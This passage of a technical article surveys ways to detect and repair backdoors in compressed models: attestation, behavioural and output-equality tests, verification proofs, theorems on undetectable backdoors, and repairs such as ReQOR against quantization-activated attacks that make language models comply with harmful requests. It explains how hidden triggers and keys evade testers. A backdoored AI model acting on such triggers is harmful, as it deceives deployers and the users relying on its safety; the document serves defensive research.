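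The tester now has to trust the maker of the hardware, which was Amazon in Schnabl and colleagues' prototype. They cite several published attacks on this kind of hardware. They also suggest running every step on hardware from several makers, so that people can choose which maker to trust. For quantization, the makers' statements would confirm each other only if every machine produced an identical file, which again requires a fixed build environment. Using more makers also increases the company's risk, because a flaw in any one maker's hardware could expose the weights.

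An attestation also covers only what the signed statement includes. In the published procedure, the statement identifies the program and contains the hashes of the two models. If the compressor also supplied an importance matrix, the statement would have to include its hash too, or nobody could tell which matrix was used. The hardware confirms only that the program ran, so somebody still has to check the code for faults.

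The prototype shows that the wider idea is practical but expensive. Schnabl and colleagues ran three benchmarks on a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B inside the protected environment. Based on the prices in their results, each token cost about 48 times as much as on an ordinary graphics processor, although they state the overhead as 21.7 times in the text. The system produced fewer than two tokens a second, compared with about 200 on the graphics processor. Most of the overhead came from using ordinary processors instead of graphics processors, and they expect it to fall to about five times with graphics processors that support the same protection. These figures are for running a model. Slow hardware is much less of a problem for compression, because a compressor has to quantize a file only once.

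The attestation proves that one version of a model came from the other, but the two can still behave very differently, as the friend-and-enemy translators did. Testing one version for backdoors therefore can't replace testing the other. Schnabl and colleagues go too far when they suggest that a company could deploy the full model and use the attestation to convince others that an audit of the compressed version is a valid approximation. Like re-derivation, attestation doesn't protect against a malicious source model.

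### When compression includes more training

All these checks depend on compression being a fixed calculation, but some methods add training, even when their names suggest otherwise. *Cross-Precision Transfer, Non-Local Context, and Capacity-Readout Boundaries of Scale Calibration* (2026) describes a procedure that starts with plain rounding or GPTQ, then adjusts the scales over hundreds of steps with Adam, a standard algorithm for training neural networks.

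If the training changes only the scales, a tester can still recompute the stored whole numbers and compare them. But the tester can't explain the scales, which have a large influence on the model because each one affects every weight in its block. To check the scales, the tester would need the training text, its order, the objective, the number of steps and a machine that does the arithmetic the same way. The experimenters in this case published a step-by-step recipe and their settings, but few people who compress models have a reason to publish that much.

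Distillation and quantization-aware training leave hardly anything to compare. Even an honestly compressed model would fail the half-step test, so the test could not distinguish it from a backdoored one. Repeating the training exactly would show only that the stated data and objective produced the file, and the compressor could have put the backdoor in the data. Unless somebody recorded or attested the training, the tester again has only a finished model and cannot see how it was trained.

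## Testing how the compressed model behaves

A tester can also run the compressed model and observe what it does. This works after any kind of compression, including distillation and other methods that involve training, where recomputing the compression is impractical. It can reveal faults even in a file that matches its source exactly.

### Faithful files that don't work

Patodiya took 35 models that can write code from Ollama's official library and ran every version of up to 8 gigabytes. All but 14 of the 305 files were quantized.

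Patodiya tested each file on 15 short Python tasks from HumanEval+, a set of 164 programming tasks with automatic tests. These were the first 15 of the 39 tasks that each of 23 working versions of Qwen2.5-Coder had solved. A file was suspect if it solved at most two while high-precision versions of the same model typically solved at least eight. Patodiya then ran the suspect files on all 164 tasks and counted those that solved fewer than 10% as non-functional.

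Seven files were non-functional. Six of them solved none of the 164 tasks and the seventh solved six. Four were versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, two of Llama-3.2-1B and one of Phi-3.5-mini. The failures therefore affected 2.3% of the files but 8.6% of the models (3 of 35). All seven were 2-bit or 3-bit versions of models with at most 4 billion weights.

The broken models produced text at normal speed without crashing, and some of it looked plausible. When Patodiya asked for a function that returns the length of a string, one version of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B wrote a fluent introduction, the function's first line and a description of what it should do, but no code to do it. Another version produced a stream of unrelated words.

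The four Qwen files and the Phi-3.5-mini file are the ones that Patodiya rebuilt exactly from the original weights without calibration, so nobody had tampered with them. For most of them, the missing calibration explains at least part of the failure. When Patodiya compressed the Qwen model again with an importance matrix and left everything else the same, the 2-bit version went from 0 to between 106 and 113 of the 164 tasks, depending on the calibration text. Two of the three 3-bit versions rose to between 76 and 89. The third never got above 30 with any calibration. (Ollama's 4-bit version solved 132.)

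The smaller Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B still worked after compression with the same uncalibrated method, so a tester has to run a compressed file to find out whether it works, even after identifying the method and rebuilding a matching file.

Treating a broken file as a sign of tampering would also be a mistake. The first version of Patodiya's study came close to this when it concluded that Ollama's conversions were defective because another publisher's files worked. But the other publisher had used calibration and Ollama hadn't, so the lack of calibration could also have caused the failures.

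The way the tester runs a model also affects the results. Two community files of a larger DeepSeek model contained no chat template, so the software fell back on a generic one, and the models solved only five and six of the 15 tasks. With the right template, they solved 13 and 15.

The 15 tasks take about 30 seconds on one consumer graphics card, so a library could run them before publishing a file. They test only Python, so a model can pass them and still fail at something else. Perplexity is another check that takes little compute. The five rebuilt files had 27 to 5,700 times the perplexity of their full-precision originals, while the 4-bit versions stayed within about 5%.

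### Answers that change while accuracy holds

A compressed model that works may still answer many questions differently from its source. Accuracy can hide this because gains and losses cancel out. *HiFA4* (2026), a paper on running language models with 4-bit arithmetic, gives the relation:

change in accuracy = (answers gained − answers lost) / number of questions

An answer is gained if the source model got it wrong and the compressed model gets it right, and lost if the reverse happens. Adding the two instead of subtracting them gives the share of answers that flipped:

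flip rate = (answers gained + answers lost) / number of questions

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, measured accuracy and the share of answers that flipped for six ways of quantizing language models. Accuracy on seven benchmarks changed by no more than about 2 percentage points, but five of the six methods flipped many answers, up to 13.6% of them.

Gains and losses balance, even though there are more ways to be wrong than right, because a model tends to be less confident in its wrong answers, so rounding changes more of them. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, 4-bit quantization changed 5.0% of Llama-2-70B's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones. For example, a model might get 600 of 1,000 questions right (these figures are invented, but the rates are similar). If compression changes 5% of the right answers, the model loses 30. If it changes 15%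 of the 400 wrong answers and half of those become right, the model gains 30. Accuracy is still 60%, but 60 answers have flipped between right and wrong, and another 30 have changed from one wrong option to another.

Perplexity has the same weakness, because it averages over many tokens and some become more likely while others become less so. It can expose a model that has collapsed, as in Patodiya's tests, but not one that has drifted. Dutta and colleagues recommend a measure called KL divergence, which compares the two models' probabilities for every possible next token:

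KL divergence = sum over tokens of p × log(p / q)

where p is the source model's probability for a token and q is the compressed model's. It is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are the same. On MMLU it ranked the compressed models in nearly the same order as their flip rates did.

More recent work describes which answers flip. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) studies reward models, which score other models' answers, and treats compression as random noise added to the margin by which one answer beats another. If the margin is m and the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, then

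chance of a flip = Φ(−|m| / σ)

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable falls below z. A margin equal to σ gives a 16% chance of a flip, and a margin of 4σ gives about 0.003%. In all 30 combinations of model and quantization method, at least 88.9% of the flips had margins below 2σ.

*The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) found the same pattern in two models that make decisions. The source version of the 27-billion-weight model was at least 90% confident on 19,233 questions. The Q4_K_M version changed four of those answers, and neither of the 8-bit versions changed any. Another 4-bit format, NVFP4, changed 28.

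Honest rounding mostly changes answers that the source model was unsure of, so a tester could look more closely at a compressed model that reverses many confident answers. For example, if the source model is almost certain that a picture shows a stop sign, rounding shouldn't change the answer to "speed limit 80". Somebody would need to try this check on models with known backdoors. A trainer who expected the check could try to evade it by making the source model less confident on pictures with the trigger.

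The flip rate, the share of decisions that change after compression, is a poor sign of tampering on its own. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026) compared image classifiers with their 8-bit versions. The versions that kept their accuracy changed 2.4% to 4.1% of the decisions. Two versions made from the same source with different calibration data disagreed with each other about as often. To learn how much disagreement is normal, a tester can make several compressed copies with different calibration data and compare them.

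### Comparing outputs without the files

Sometimes the tester can only send prompts to a model on a company's servers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduces a test for this situation. It compares the service's outputs with those of a trusted copy of the model and assesses whether both could come from the same model.

In their simulations, the tester takes 25 prompts and collects about ten completions of each from both models. For any two completions of the same prompt, the tester counts the positions at which they have the same token. The distance between the models is then

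distance = average matches within A + average matches within B − 2 × average matches between A and B

If two completions from A match at 12 positions on average, two from B also match at 12, and one from A and one from B match at 10, the distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 10) = 4. Two samples from the same model would give a distance near zero. To measure how much the distance varies by chance, the tester draws two samples from the trusted model, calculates the distance between them, and repeats this 1,000 times. A service fails if its distance is larger than 95% of these distances.

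With ten completions per prompt, the test's median detection rate was 77.4% across several kinds of quantization and a watermark. It was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than a dollar per audit. The outputs of 11 services differed from those of the weights Meta had released.

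The flagged difference may come from quantization, further training or a wrongly set option, and the flag doesn't show which. A tester looking for tampering should compare the service with a copy compressed by the method the company claims to have used. The original model is the wrong reference for this purpose, because even an honestly compressed copy is supposed to fail this test.

*DiFR* (2025) describes a second test, by Zhu and colleagues, that uses only one completion per prompt from the service. The tester samples about 100 completions from a trusted local copy and checks where the service's completion ranks among them in probability. If the two models are the same, every rank should be equally common.

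Patodiya cites a later study by Cai and colleagues that found output checks unreliable when a service substitutes a quantized model or makes only a partial substitution. Partial substitution is hard to detect because it changes the average output less. If a service sends one request in ten to a different model, its average output moves only a tenth as far from the original's as it would under full substitution. The distance that Gao and colleagues use is squared, so it shrinks to a hundredth. Even under full substitution, a test with a detection rate of 77.4% misses nearly one case in four.

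Neither test is likely to find a backdoor with a secret trigger, because two models can give the same outputs on all 25 prompts and still differ completely on a prompt that contains the trigger.

### Changes in refusals

Honest compression can also weaken a model's safety training. The largest drops in refusals that Kadadekar measured after honest compression were nearly as large as the change caused by the attack that Seo and colleagues tested. The two studies used different models and prompts, but a tester who saw a change of 60 percentage points could not tell from the number alone whether it was deliberate.

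The right comparison depends on whether the tester suspects the compressor or the trainer. To check the compressor, the tester can compress the same source model with the same method and give both compressed versions the same harmful requests. If the tester's copy refuses just as rarely, the compressor probably added nothing. But if the trainer planted a backdoor that compression activates, the tester's copy will have it too, so the tester also needs to know how similar clean models behave after the same compression. In Kadadekar's tests, this varied greatly between models.

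Testers need many prompts to detect a small change in behavior. If two equally safe models each refuse about 80% of harmful requests, and the tester gives each model a different set of 100, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 11 percentage points between their refusal rates. With 1,000 requests each, that gap falls to about 3.5 points. Using the same requests for both models usually narrows it further.

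Testers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is a refusal, and compressing that judge can change its verdicts. In the tests of language models as judges in *The Vulnerability Window*, compressing Qwen2.5-3B to 4 bits changed 37.6% of its verdicts. The bell-curve formula had predicted 23.6%. A tester should therefore use the same judge for the original and compressed models, preferably at full precision, and check some of its verdicts by hand.

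The testing software can be wrong too. Patodiya's scorer at first marked one programming task as failed for every file, because the task's slow tests could exceed the time limit when many ran at once. Kim, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *The Mask Is Not the Model*, check language models for a different fault, in which later words in a text influence how the model processes earlier ones. Before reporting that a model is free of this fault, they plant 24 examples of it in the model and confirm that their test finds them all. A tester looking for weakened refusals could take a similar precaution by making a copy that complies too readily and checking that the test flags it.

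### How many prompts a tester needs

Suppose a model misbehaves on a fraction p of all prompts. A random prompt fails to show it with probability 1 − p, so n random prompts all fail to show it with probability (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, this has to be no more than 0.05, which gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small.

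| The model misbehaves on | Prompts for a 95% chance of seeing it | Time at two seconds a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 prompt in 100 | 300 | 10 minutes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 17 hours |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 69 days |

Two seconds is roughly what one of Patodiya's programming tasks took.

The formula also limits what a tester can conclude from finding no problems. After 30,000 prompts without one, the tester can be 95% confident that the model misbehaves on fewer than 1 prompt in 10,000. At just under that rate, a service that handles a million requests a day could still produce almost 100 bad answers daily.

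The same limitation applied when Patodiya checked whether the 15-task screen had missed any broken files. Patodiya ran more tasks on 56 randomly chosen files that the screen had not flagged, and all 56 files worked. The rule above would put the upper limit on the share of broken files at about 3/56, or 5%. Patodiya's more cautious calculation, which allows for uneven sampling across model families and counts one replaced file as a failure, puts it at 9.9%, so up to 22 of the 223 unflagged files could have been broken.

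All this assumes that the test prompts are a random sample of what users will ask and that the tester recognizes a bad answer. A few prompts of the right kind may be enough to expose a compressed model that misbehaves on ordinary requests, as in the attack that Seo and colleagues tested.

A secret trigger is a different matter, because ordinary prompts practically never contain it. A phrase of five tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has

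100,000^5 = 10^25

possibilities. At a billion prompts a second, trying them all would take more than 300 million years. Real vocabularies can be larger still. Gao and colleagues give 128,256 tokens for Llama 3, which makes about 3.5 × 10^25 phrases. Fitting a thousand different phrases into each prompt would cut the time to about 300,000 years.

These figures apply to a backdoor that responds only to the exact phrase. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that part of a trigger is sometimes enough. If a single token can activate the backdoor, a tester could try every token in a vocabulary of 100,000 in just over two days, at two seconds each, but would still have to notice the misbehaviour when it appeared. If the backdoor needs more of the phrase, the tester has to reconstruct the phrase from the model instead of guessing it.

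### Proving how far two models can differ

A mathematical proof can cover inputs that nobody has tried. *QEBVerif* tries to prove a limit on the difference between a network and its quantized version. For a chosen input x₀, a radius r and a limit ε, the claim is that

|f̂(x) − f(x)| < ε for every input x within r of x₀

where f is the source model and f̂ the compressed one. "Within r" means that no single number in the input changes by more than r. For a picture with 256 brightness levels and r = 3, every pixel may become up to three levels lighter or darker.

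If the proof succeeds for all the outputs and the source model's first choice leads by more than 2ε throughout the region, compression can't change the answer there. The first choice's score can fall by at most ε, and any other score can rise by at most ε.

*QEBVerif* calculates the possible error one layer at a time. For example, suppose a unit multiplies two inputs, a and b, by weights of 0.237 and 0.26 and adds the results. If compression stores both weights as 0.25, the output changes by 0.013a − 0.010b. If a and b are each between 0 and 1, the error is between −0.010 and 0.013. The next layer multiplies this range by its own weights and adds its own rounding errors. The ranges grow quickly because the calculation may combine the worst cases of several errors even if no actual input could cause them all at once. If the final range is too wide to prove the limit, *QEBVerif* passes the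 problem to a slower, exact solver.

The largest network tested had 4,890 neurons and about 4 million weights, and recognized handwritten digits. For its 8-bit version, the layer-by-layer method proved 27 of 150 proposed limits, taking about four and a half minutes per attempt. For the smallest digit network, it proved 136 of 150, taking little more than a second per attempt. Some of the unproved limits may be false, so an unproved limit is not necessarily a failure of the method.

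Later work has made some of these calculations faster or tighter, but hasn't scaled them to networks near the size of a language model. *MUC-G4* (2025) reuses parts of a proof about the original network when checking the compressed one. This works better for quantized networks than for pruned ones, and its overall speed may be unsatisfactory, according to the paper. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) tracks how errors in different parts of a network depend on each other. The researchers tested their method on ten aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each with only 300 hidden neurons. For the smallest regions, its error ranges were about a sixth as wide as those from *QEBVerif*'s layer-by-layer method and took less than a quarter of the time to compute.

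For larger regions, *QEBVerif* gave narrower ranges, but neither method did well. When Debbas and colleagues increased the radius from 3 to 26, the average width of their range rose from 1.4 to 706, and *QEBVerif*'s rose from 8.5 to 435. This is a serious problem for anyone looking for backdoors, because a white square on a stop sign changes some pixels by far more than three brightness levels. A proof about the small region around the plain sign therefore doesn't cover the sign with the square, and a region large enough to include every possible patch would probably produce a range too wide to be useful.

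*SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) proves only that the two networks stay close on at least a given share of a region, such as 99.99%. The paper applies this method to pruned image classifiers with five layers of 2,048 neurons, or about 23 million weights. But a backdoor could be active in the remaining 0.01%, since a trigger needs only a tiny share of all possible inputs.

Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small language model by current standards, has about 130 times as many weights as those classifiers. It also isn't clear what region around a prompt a useful proof should cover, because a word can't be changed slightly the way a pixel's brightness can.

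## Proofs that detection can fail, and repairs that need no detection

Proofs about small networks can rule out a change in behaviour over a limited set of inputs. But cryptographers have proved that, for some kinds of model, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no practical test will find. Every detector for finished models relies on a guess about the backdoor, and where the cryptographers' proofs apply, a better guess wouldn't help.

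### What it means for a backdoor to be undetectable

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for deciding on loans. The bank can measure the model's accuracy on records it has held back. But the company may have kept a secret key that lets it alter any application slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves the loan. The company could then sell this service to applicants.

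Their definition compares two training procedures. The honest one returns a model h. The dishonest one returns a model h̃ and a key, and anyone with the key can change an input slightly so that h̃ gives the opposite answer. A test A takes a model and returns 1 for "backdoored" or 0 for "clean". The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test satisfies

|P(A(h̃) = 1) − P(A(h) = 1)| ≤ a negligible amount

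The left-hand side is the test's advantage, the gap between its detection rate and its false-positive rate. A detector that flags 90% of backdoored models and 10% of clean ones has an advantage of 0.8. One that flags every model has an advantage of zero. In the coin-toss game described earlier, the test can give the right verdict with probability

1/2 + advantage / 2

so a tester with a negligible advantage might as well guess.

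"Efficient" and "negligible" are defined here in terms of a number n that measures the size of the problem, such as the length of the input. The running time of an efficient test grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. A negligible amount eventually shrinks faster than 1/n³, 1/n¹⁰⁰ or any other fixed power of 1/n. The theorems therefore describe what happens as n grows, and don't establish how many years it would take to search a particular model.

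### Testers with queries and testers with the weights

How much a theorem proves depends on what the tester can examine. Goldwasser and colleagues' most general result applies to any classifier, however it was trained, but it assumes the tester can only send inputs to the model and look at the answers. It also assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but most of modern cryptography depends on them.

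The backdoored model gives the same answers as the original except on inputs prepared with the key. A tester would have to find one of those inputs without the key to tell the two models apart by queries. Anyone who could do that could also forge a digital signature, which is infeasible if one-way functions exist.

This result doesn't hold for a tester who has the weights. In their lecture notes *Backdoors in ML Models*, Vaikuntanathan, Choi and Wu (2026) point out that such a tester could find the added mechanism by inspecting the network. But according to Goldwasser and colleagues, even this tester couldn't efficiently find an input that triggers it. The tester might know that someone had tampered with the model and still be unable to demonstrate any misbehaviour.

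Their results for a tester with full access are stronger but cover far fewer models. One covers random Fourier features, a method that sets the first layer's weights to fixed random numbers and trains only the second layer. The other covers a similarly simple network with one hidden layer. In both cases, the dishonest trainer uses the agreed data and training method and tampers only with the random numbers. The tester can see the weights, the training data and even the random numbers.

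For random Fourier features, an efficient test with a useful advantage would also solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. One is estimating the shortest distance between two points of a grid. Encryption meant to withstand quantum computers relies on these problems being hard, so cryptographers have studied them closely. The result for the other network assumes that a different problem is hard, that of finding a faint pattern in a few of many noisy measurements.

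### A backdoor that unlimited computing power can't reliably find

A tester with unlimited computing time might still find the 2022 backdoors. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) prove a result that holds however long the test runs. They use the total variation distance, the largest advantage that any test could have. If this distance is 0.01, for example, no tester can be right more than 50.5% of the time in the coin-toss game.

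Their theorem applies to deep networks that meet three conditions. The first layer must consist of fixed random numbers drawn from a bell curve, and must have many fewer outputs than inputs. The later layers must not stretch or shrink the distance between two inputs too much. The inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range, such as the brightness of pixels. If the first layer has n inputs and m outputs, the total variation distance is at most about

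√(m / n)

apart from a constant and a slowly growing factor.

The backdoor's key also works differently, turning any input into a very different one with nearly the same output rather than making a small change to the input that changes the answer. In a demonstration, Bogdanov and colleagues trained a network that converts pictures of clothes into lists of numbers for comparison. When they altered a picture of an ankle boot, its numbers stayed closer to the original's than those of another ankle boot did. A system that relied on such comparisons could report a false match.

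The hiding doesn't depend on any unproved assumption. Bogdanov and colleagues need the lattice assumption only to show that nobody without the key can efficiently find such pairs of inputs. They also searched for pairs without the key, in a single layer with 100 inputs and 10 outputs. The best of three search methods got the distance between the two outputs no lower than 0.03, while the key gave a distance of 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰. They note that the 2022 backdoor for random Fourier features lacks this protection, because someone without its key can efficiently find even more effective changes to an input than the key provides.

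The new guarantee is weak for small networks. Bogdanov and colleagues show that a simple test, adding up the squares of the first layer's weights, already has an advantage of roughly √(m/n). The first layer of their demonstration network has 784 inputs (n) and 256 outputs (m), so this is about 0.57. They leave the exact distance for networks of this kind to future work. Some of their experiments also used a stronger backdoor than the theorem allows, which a test with enough computing time could detect. They think it plausible that no efficient test could detect it, but they haven't proved this.

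| Result | What the tester has | Models covered | Assumption behind the hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, 2022 | Queries only | Any classifier | One-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, 2022 | Weights and training data | Random Fourier features | Lattice problems are hard |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, 2022 | Weights and training data | Random networks with one hidden layer | Finding a faint pattern in noisy data is hard |
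| Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026 | Weights and unlimited time | Deep networks that meet the three conditions | None |

### What the theorems leave open

The theorems show only that some backdoors can stay hidden. Detectors have caught many backdoors that researchers planted by training on poisoned examples. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that kind of backdoor to fail to meet their definition of undetectable, because existing tests can detect the traces it leaves.

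The full-access theorems don't cover practical language models either, because their trainers adjust the first layer along with the rest. The conditions of Bogdanov and colleagues are hard to meet even for an ordinary classifier with ten classes, because its later layers must reduce many numbers to ten. They mention a 2024 extension of the earlier work to language models, but it requires even the models without a backdoor to contain scrambled programs, and the scrambling method is still far too slow for practical use. A backdoor in a language model may still be impossible to find in practice, even though nobody has proved it.

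The theorems also don't show that a backdoor still works after compression. Goldwasser and colleagues studied one later change to a model, further training by gradient descent, and proved that a trainer can make any network immune to it. They leave open whether backdoors hidden from a tester who has the weights can survive such training. Rounding each weight to one of 256 values is a different operation. It would probably destroy most of the advantage that the key gives in the experiments of Bogdanov and colleagues, because two outputs that agree to nine decimal places are unlikely to agree that closely afterwards.

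The hiding carries over to compressed models if the tester has the weights. If an efficient test could tell compressed backdoored models from compressed clean ones, a tester could compress any source model and run the test on the result. This would be an efficient way to tell the source models apart, which the theorem rules out. For the same reason, a compression-activated backdoor that is easy to find after compression can't be undetectable in the formal sense.

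### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Even an undetectable backdoor may be removable. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares removing a backdoor without detecting it to washing hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

They build on an old technique for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds or subtracts two numbers and keeps the last six digits of the result, but is wrong for a random 15% of inputs. A user who wants to know 37 + 45 may be unlucky enough to have chosen one of those. So the user picks a random number, say 200,000, and runs the program three times:

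1. 37 + 200,000 = 200,037
2. 45 − 200,000 = 800,045, because the count wraps round at a million
3. 200,037 + 800,045 = 82, keeping only the last six digits

The random number cancels out, and the program never has to add 37 and 45 directly. All three results are right about 61% of the time (0.85³). The user can correct the program without finding out where it is wrong by repeating this 101 times with new random numbers and taking the majority answer, which will be right about 99% of the time.

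A defender can similarly get a model's answer for one important input by querying the model on other inputs, which look like random samples from the whole population, and calculating the answer from the results. A trainer who has corrupted the model's answer to the important input gains little, because the model must still be right on most other inputs to pass an accuracy test.

This works only if some rule relates the correct answers to different inputs, as in addition. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that it works if the correct answers are close to a weighted sum of the inputs or to a polynomial. In these two cases the defender corrects one answer at a time. For a third group, the Fourier-heavy functions, the defender can produce an entire clean model. This group includes shallow decision trees and yes-or-no rules that depend on only a few features of the input. In all three cases the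 defender only needs to query the model and makes no assumption about the backdoor. But the correction must also take fewer resources than training a new model, or the defender would have no reason to keep the suspect one.

The method guarantees essentially the same answer whether or not the original model had a backdoor, but it doesn't guarantee a correct answer for every input. In the bank example, a secret alteration to an application would no longer help the applicant, although the corrected model could still misjudge some loans.

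A simpler approach is randomized smoothing, which averages the model's answers over inputs close to the one being checked. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that it can remove backdoors that work through small changes to the input, provided that the correct answers vary smoothly. But the defender has to decide in advance how far from the input to sample, and Vaikuntanathan and colleagues note that an attacker can design a backdoor to evade any fixed choice. A trainer could also corrupt every answer near one input while barely changing the model's overall accuracy. Averaging nearby answers would then give another wrong answer, whereas queries spread over the whole population of inputs would mostly avoid the corrupted region.

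No known rule lets a defender calculate a chatbot's correct reply to one request from its replies to random other requests. The 2024 results are therefore evidence only that removal without detection is possible in principle, and Goldwasser and colleagues call them preliminary.

### When a defender can recognize the trigger

A defender may also be able to catch the trigger when it arrives, without having found it beforehand. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, describe this as a game:

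1. The attacker chooses a clean function f, which answers yes or no, and the distribution that inputs come from.
2. Chance picks one input from that distribution as the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function that answers differently on the trigger but agrees with f on all except a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender gets either the clean function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to say which.

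The trigger has to be random, because if the attacker could choose it, nothing would distinguish the original function from the altered one and the defender could only guess.

How well the defender can do depends on how flexible the functions are. Christiano and colleagues measure this with the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs for which the available functions can produce every possible pattern of yes and no. With unlimited computing time, the defender's best chance of winning is about

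1 − constant × (VC dimension) × ε

or one half, if that is larger. If the VC dimension is 1,000 and the backdoor changes one answer in a million, the product is only 0.001, so the defender nearly always wins. If it changes one answer in a thousand, the product is 1 and the formula promises nothing better than a guess.

The defender wins by predicting the answer to the suspicious input from a small random sample of the model's answers to other inputs. The sample has to be small so that it probably misses the few answers the attacker changed. The defender repeats this with new samples, takes a vote among the predictions, and flags the input if the result differs from the model's actual answer.

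Limits on computing time change the result. Christiano and colleagues prove that if a defender can learn a class of functions efficiently from examples, the defender can also protect it efficiently. For decision trees of moderate size, when all inputs are equally likely, checking an input takes no longer than running the tree once. But under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence works for all programs of moderate size, or for all neural networks, since networks can reproduce any such program. A practical defence therefore has to use something particular about the model or the attack.

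### Repairing a model after compression

For compression-activated backdoors, the deployer may have that kind of advantage in the form of a full-precision copy of the model, in which the backdoor is inactive. If the trainer is honest and only the compressor is under suspicion, the deployer can discard the delivered file and compress the source model again with trusted tools. This removes anything the compressor added, without the deployer having to find it.

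If the trainer is dishonest, compressing the model again activates the backdoor again. *ReQOR*, the repair method of Seo and colleagues, instead moves the compressed model's internal calculations back towards those of the source. It treats the model as a series of modules, each of which multiplies its input by one grid of weights, and has five steps:

1. Run the compressed model on 50 ordinary prompts, letting it write up to 16 tokens for each, and record the inputs that reach each module.
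2. Give every recorded input to both the compressed and the full-precision version of that module, and subtract one output from the other.
3. Find the directions in which these differences are largest.
4. Correct the compressed module's output along those directions and leave the rest unchanged.
5. Store the corrections as a small set of extra weights, so that the deployer no longer needs the source model to run the repaired one.

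Both versions of a module must get the same input, because otherwise the difference would include errors from earlier modules. Write F for the full-precision module and Q for the compressed one, and let x_F and x_Q be the inputs that reach them in their own models. The total difference in output is

F(x_F) − Q(x_Q) = [F(x_Q) − Q(x_Q)] + [F(x_F) − F(x_Q)]

The first bracket is the difference that this module's compression causes, and the second is the difference carried over from earlier modules. *ReQOR* measures and repairs only the first.

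A module with two outputs illustrates the third step. On one input, the full-precision version gives 3.0 and 1.0, and the compressed version gives 2.2 and 0.9, so the differences are 0.8 and 0.1. If most inputs show the same pattern, the dominant direction is close to the first output alone. Correcting along that one direction gives about 3.0 and 0.9, which removes most of the error. Real modules have thousands of outputs, and a direction is usually a mixture of many of them.

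The repair's success depends on which directions it corrects. In three representative cases, Seo and colleagues corrected 32 directions in each module. When they chose the directions with the largest differences in output, the attacks never succeeded. When they chose 32 random directions, the attacks succeeded almost as often as with no repair. Correcting a single direction per module was also enough in these cases, but only if it came from the differences in output. When they used the largest direction in the weights' rounding errors instead, the attacks still succeeded 30% of the time on average.

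*ReQOR* is closely related to QERA and EoRA, two existing methods for improving the quality of compressed models. According to Seo and colleagues, all three give the same correction for modules that only multiply by weights, if the methods use the same recorded inputs. A deployer who applied QERA or EoRA to improve quality might therefore also weaken a backdoor.

### How the repairs compare

Seo and colleagues compared *ReQOR* with four other repairs. The simplest adds random noise to the weights, which can disturb the exact values that an attack depends on. QVec counteracts the overall shift that quantization causes in the weights. FlipGuard changes the weights that have large rounding errors, and QuantGuard uses gradients to decide whether to round each weight up or down.

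The table shows results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. ELQ and ACL are two of the tested attacks. The percentages show how often each attack made the compressed model comply with harmful requests, averaged over three quantization formats. The MMLU scores are averages over all the attacks on this model. The noise level is the standard deviation of the random numbers added to the weights.

| Version | Attack results used to choose settings? | ELQ success | ACL success | MMLU |
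|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | Not applicable | 0% | 14.89% | 64.36% |
| Quantized, no repair | Not applicable | 82.00% | 88.22% | 60.70% |
| Noise of 0.001 | Yes | 0% | 0.22% | 60.19% |
| Noise of 0.0001 | Yes | 0% | 33.11% | 61.79% |
| QVec | Yes | 0% | 0% | 55.15% |
| FlipGuard | Yes | 0% | 22.67% | 57.85% |
| QuantGuard | No | 0% | 0.22% | 61.14% |
| *ReQOR*, 32 directions | No | 0% | 2.44% | 62.44% |
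| *ReQOR*, all directions found | No | 0% | 0% | 63.67% |

All five methods stopped the ELQ attack on this model, so the fall from 82% to zero doesn't show that *ReQOR* works better than the others against it. *ReQOR* did preserve the model's general knowledge better than the others. QVec was just as effective against both attacks but lowered the model's MMLU score by more than five points.

A deployer who doesn't know which attack to measure can judge the two noise levels only by the quality of the model. The smaller level gave a higher MMLU score on all four models in the main tests, so the deployer would probably choose it. But it is also the weaker defence, and in one case an attack still succeeded nearly 48% of the time. QVec and FlipGuard have the same problem, although Seo and colleagues avoided it in their tests by using fixed settings from earlier studies.

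The repairs differed more clearly against another type of attack, which distorts the set of rounded values available to the weights. Averaged over eight cases, this attack succeeded 68% of the time with no repair, 59% with noise, 66% with QVec and 69% with QuantGuard. *ReQOR* reduced the success rate to 7% with 32 directions and 0.3% with all of them. Seo and colleagues suggest that QuantGuard fails against this attack because it can only choose between rounded values that are already distorted.

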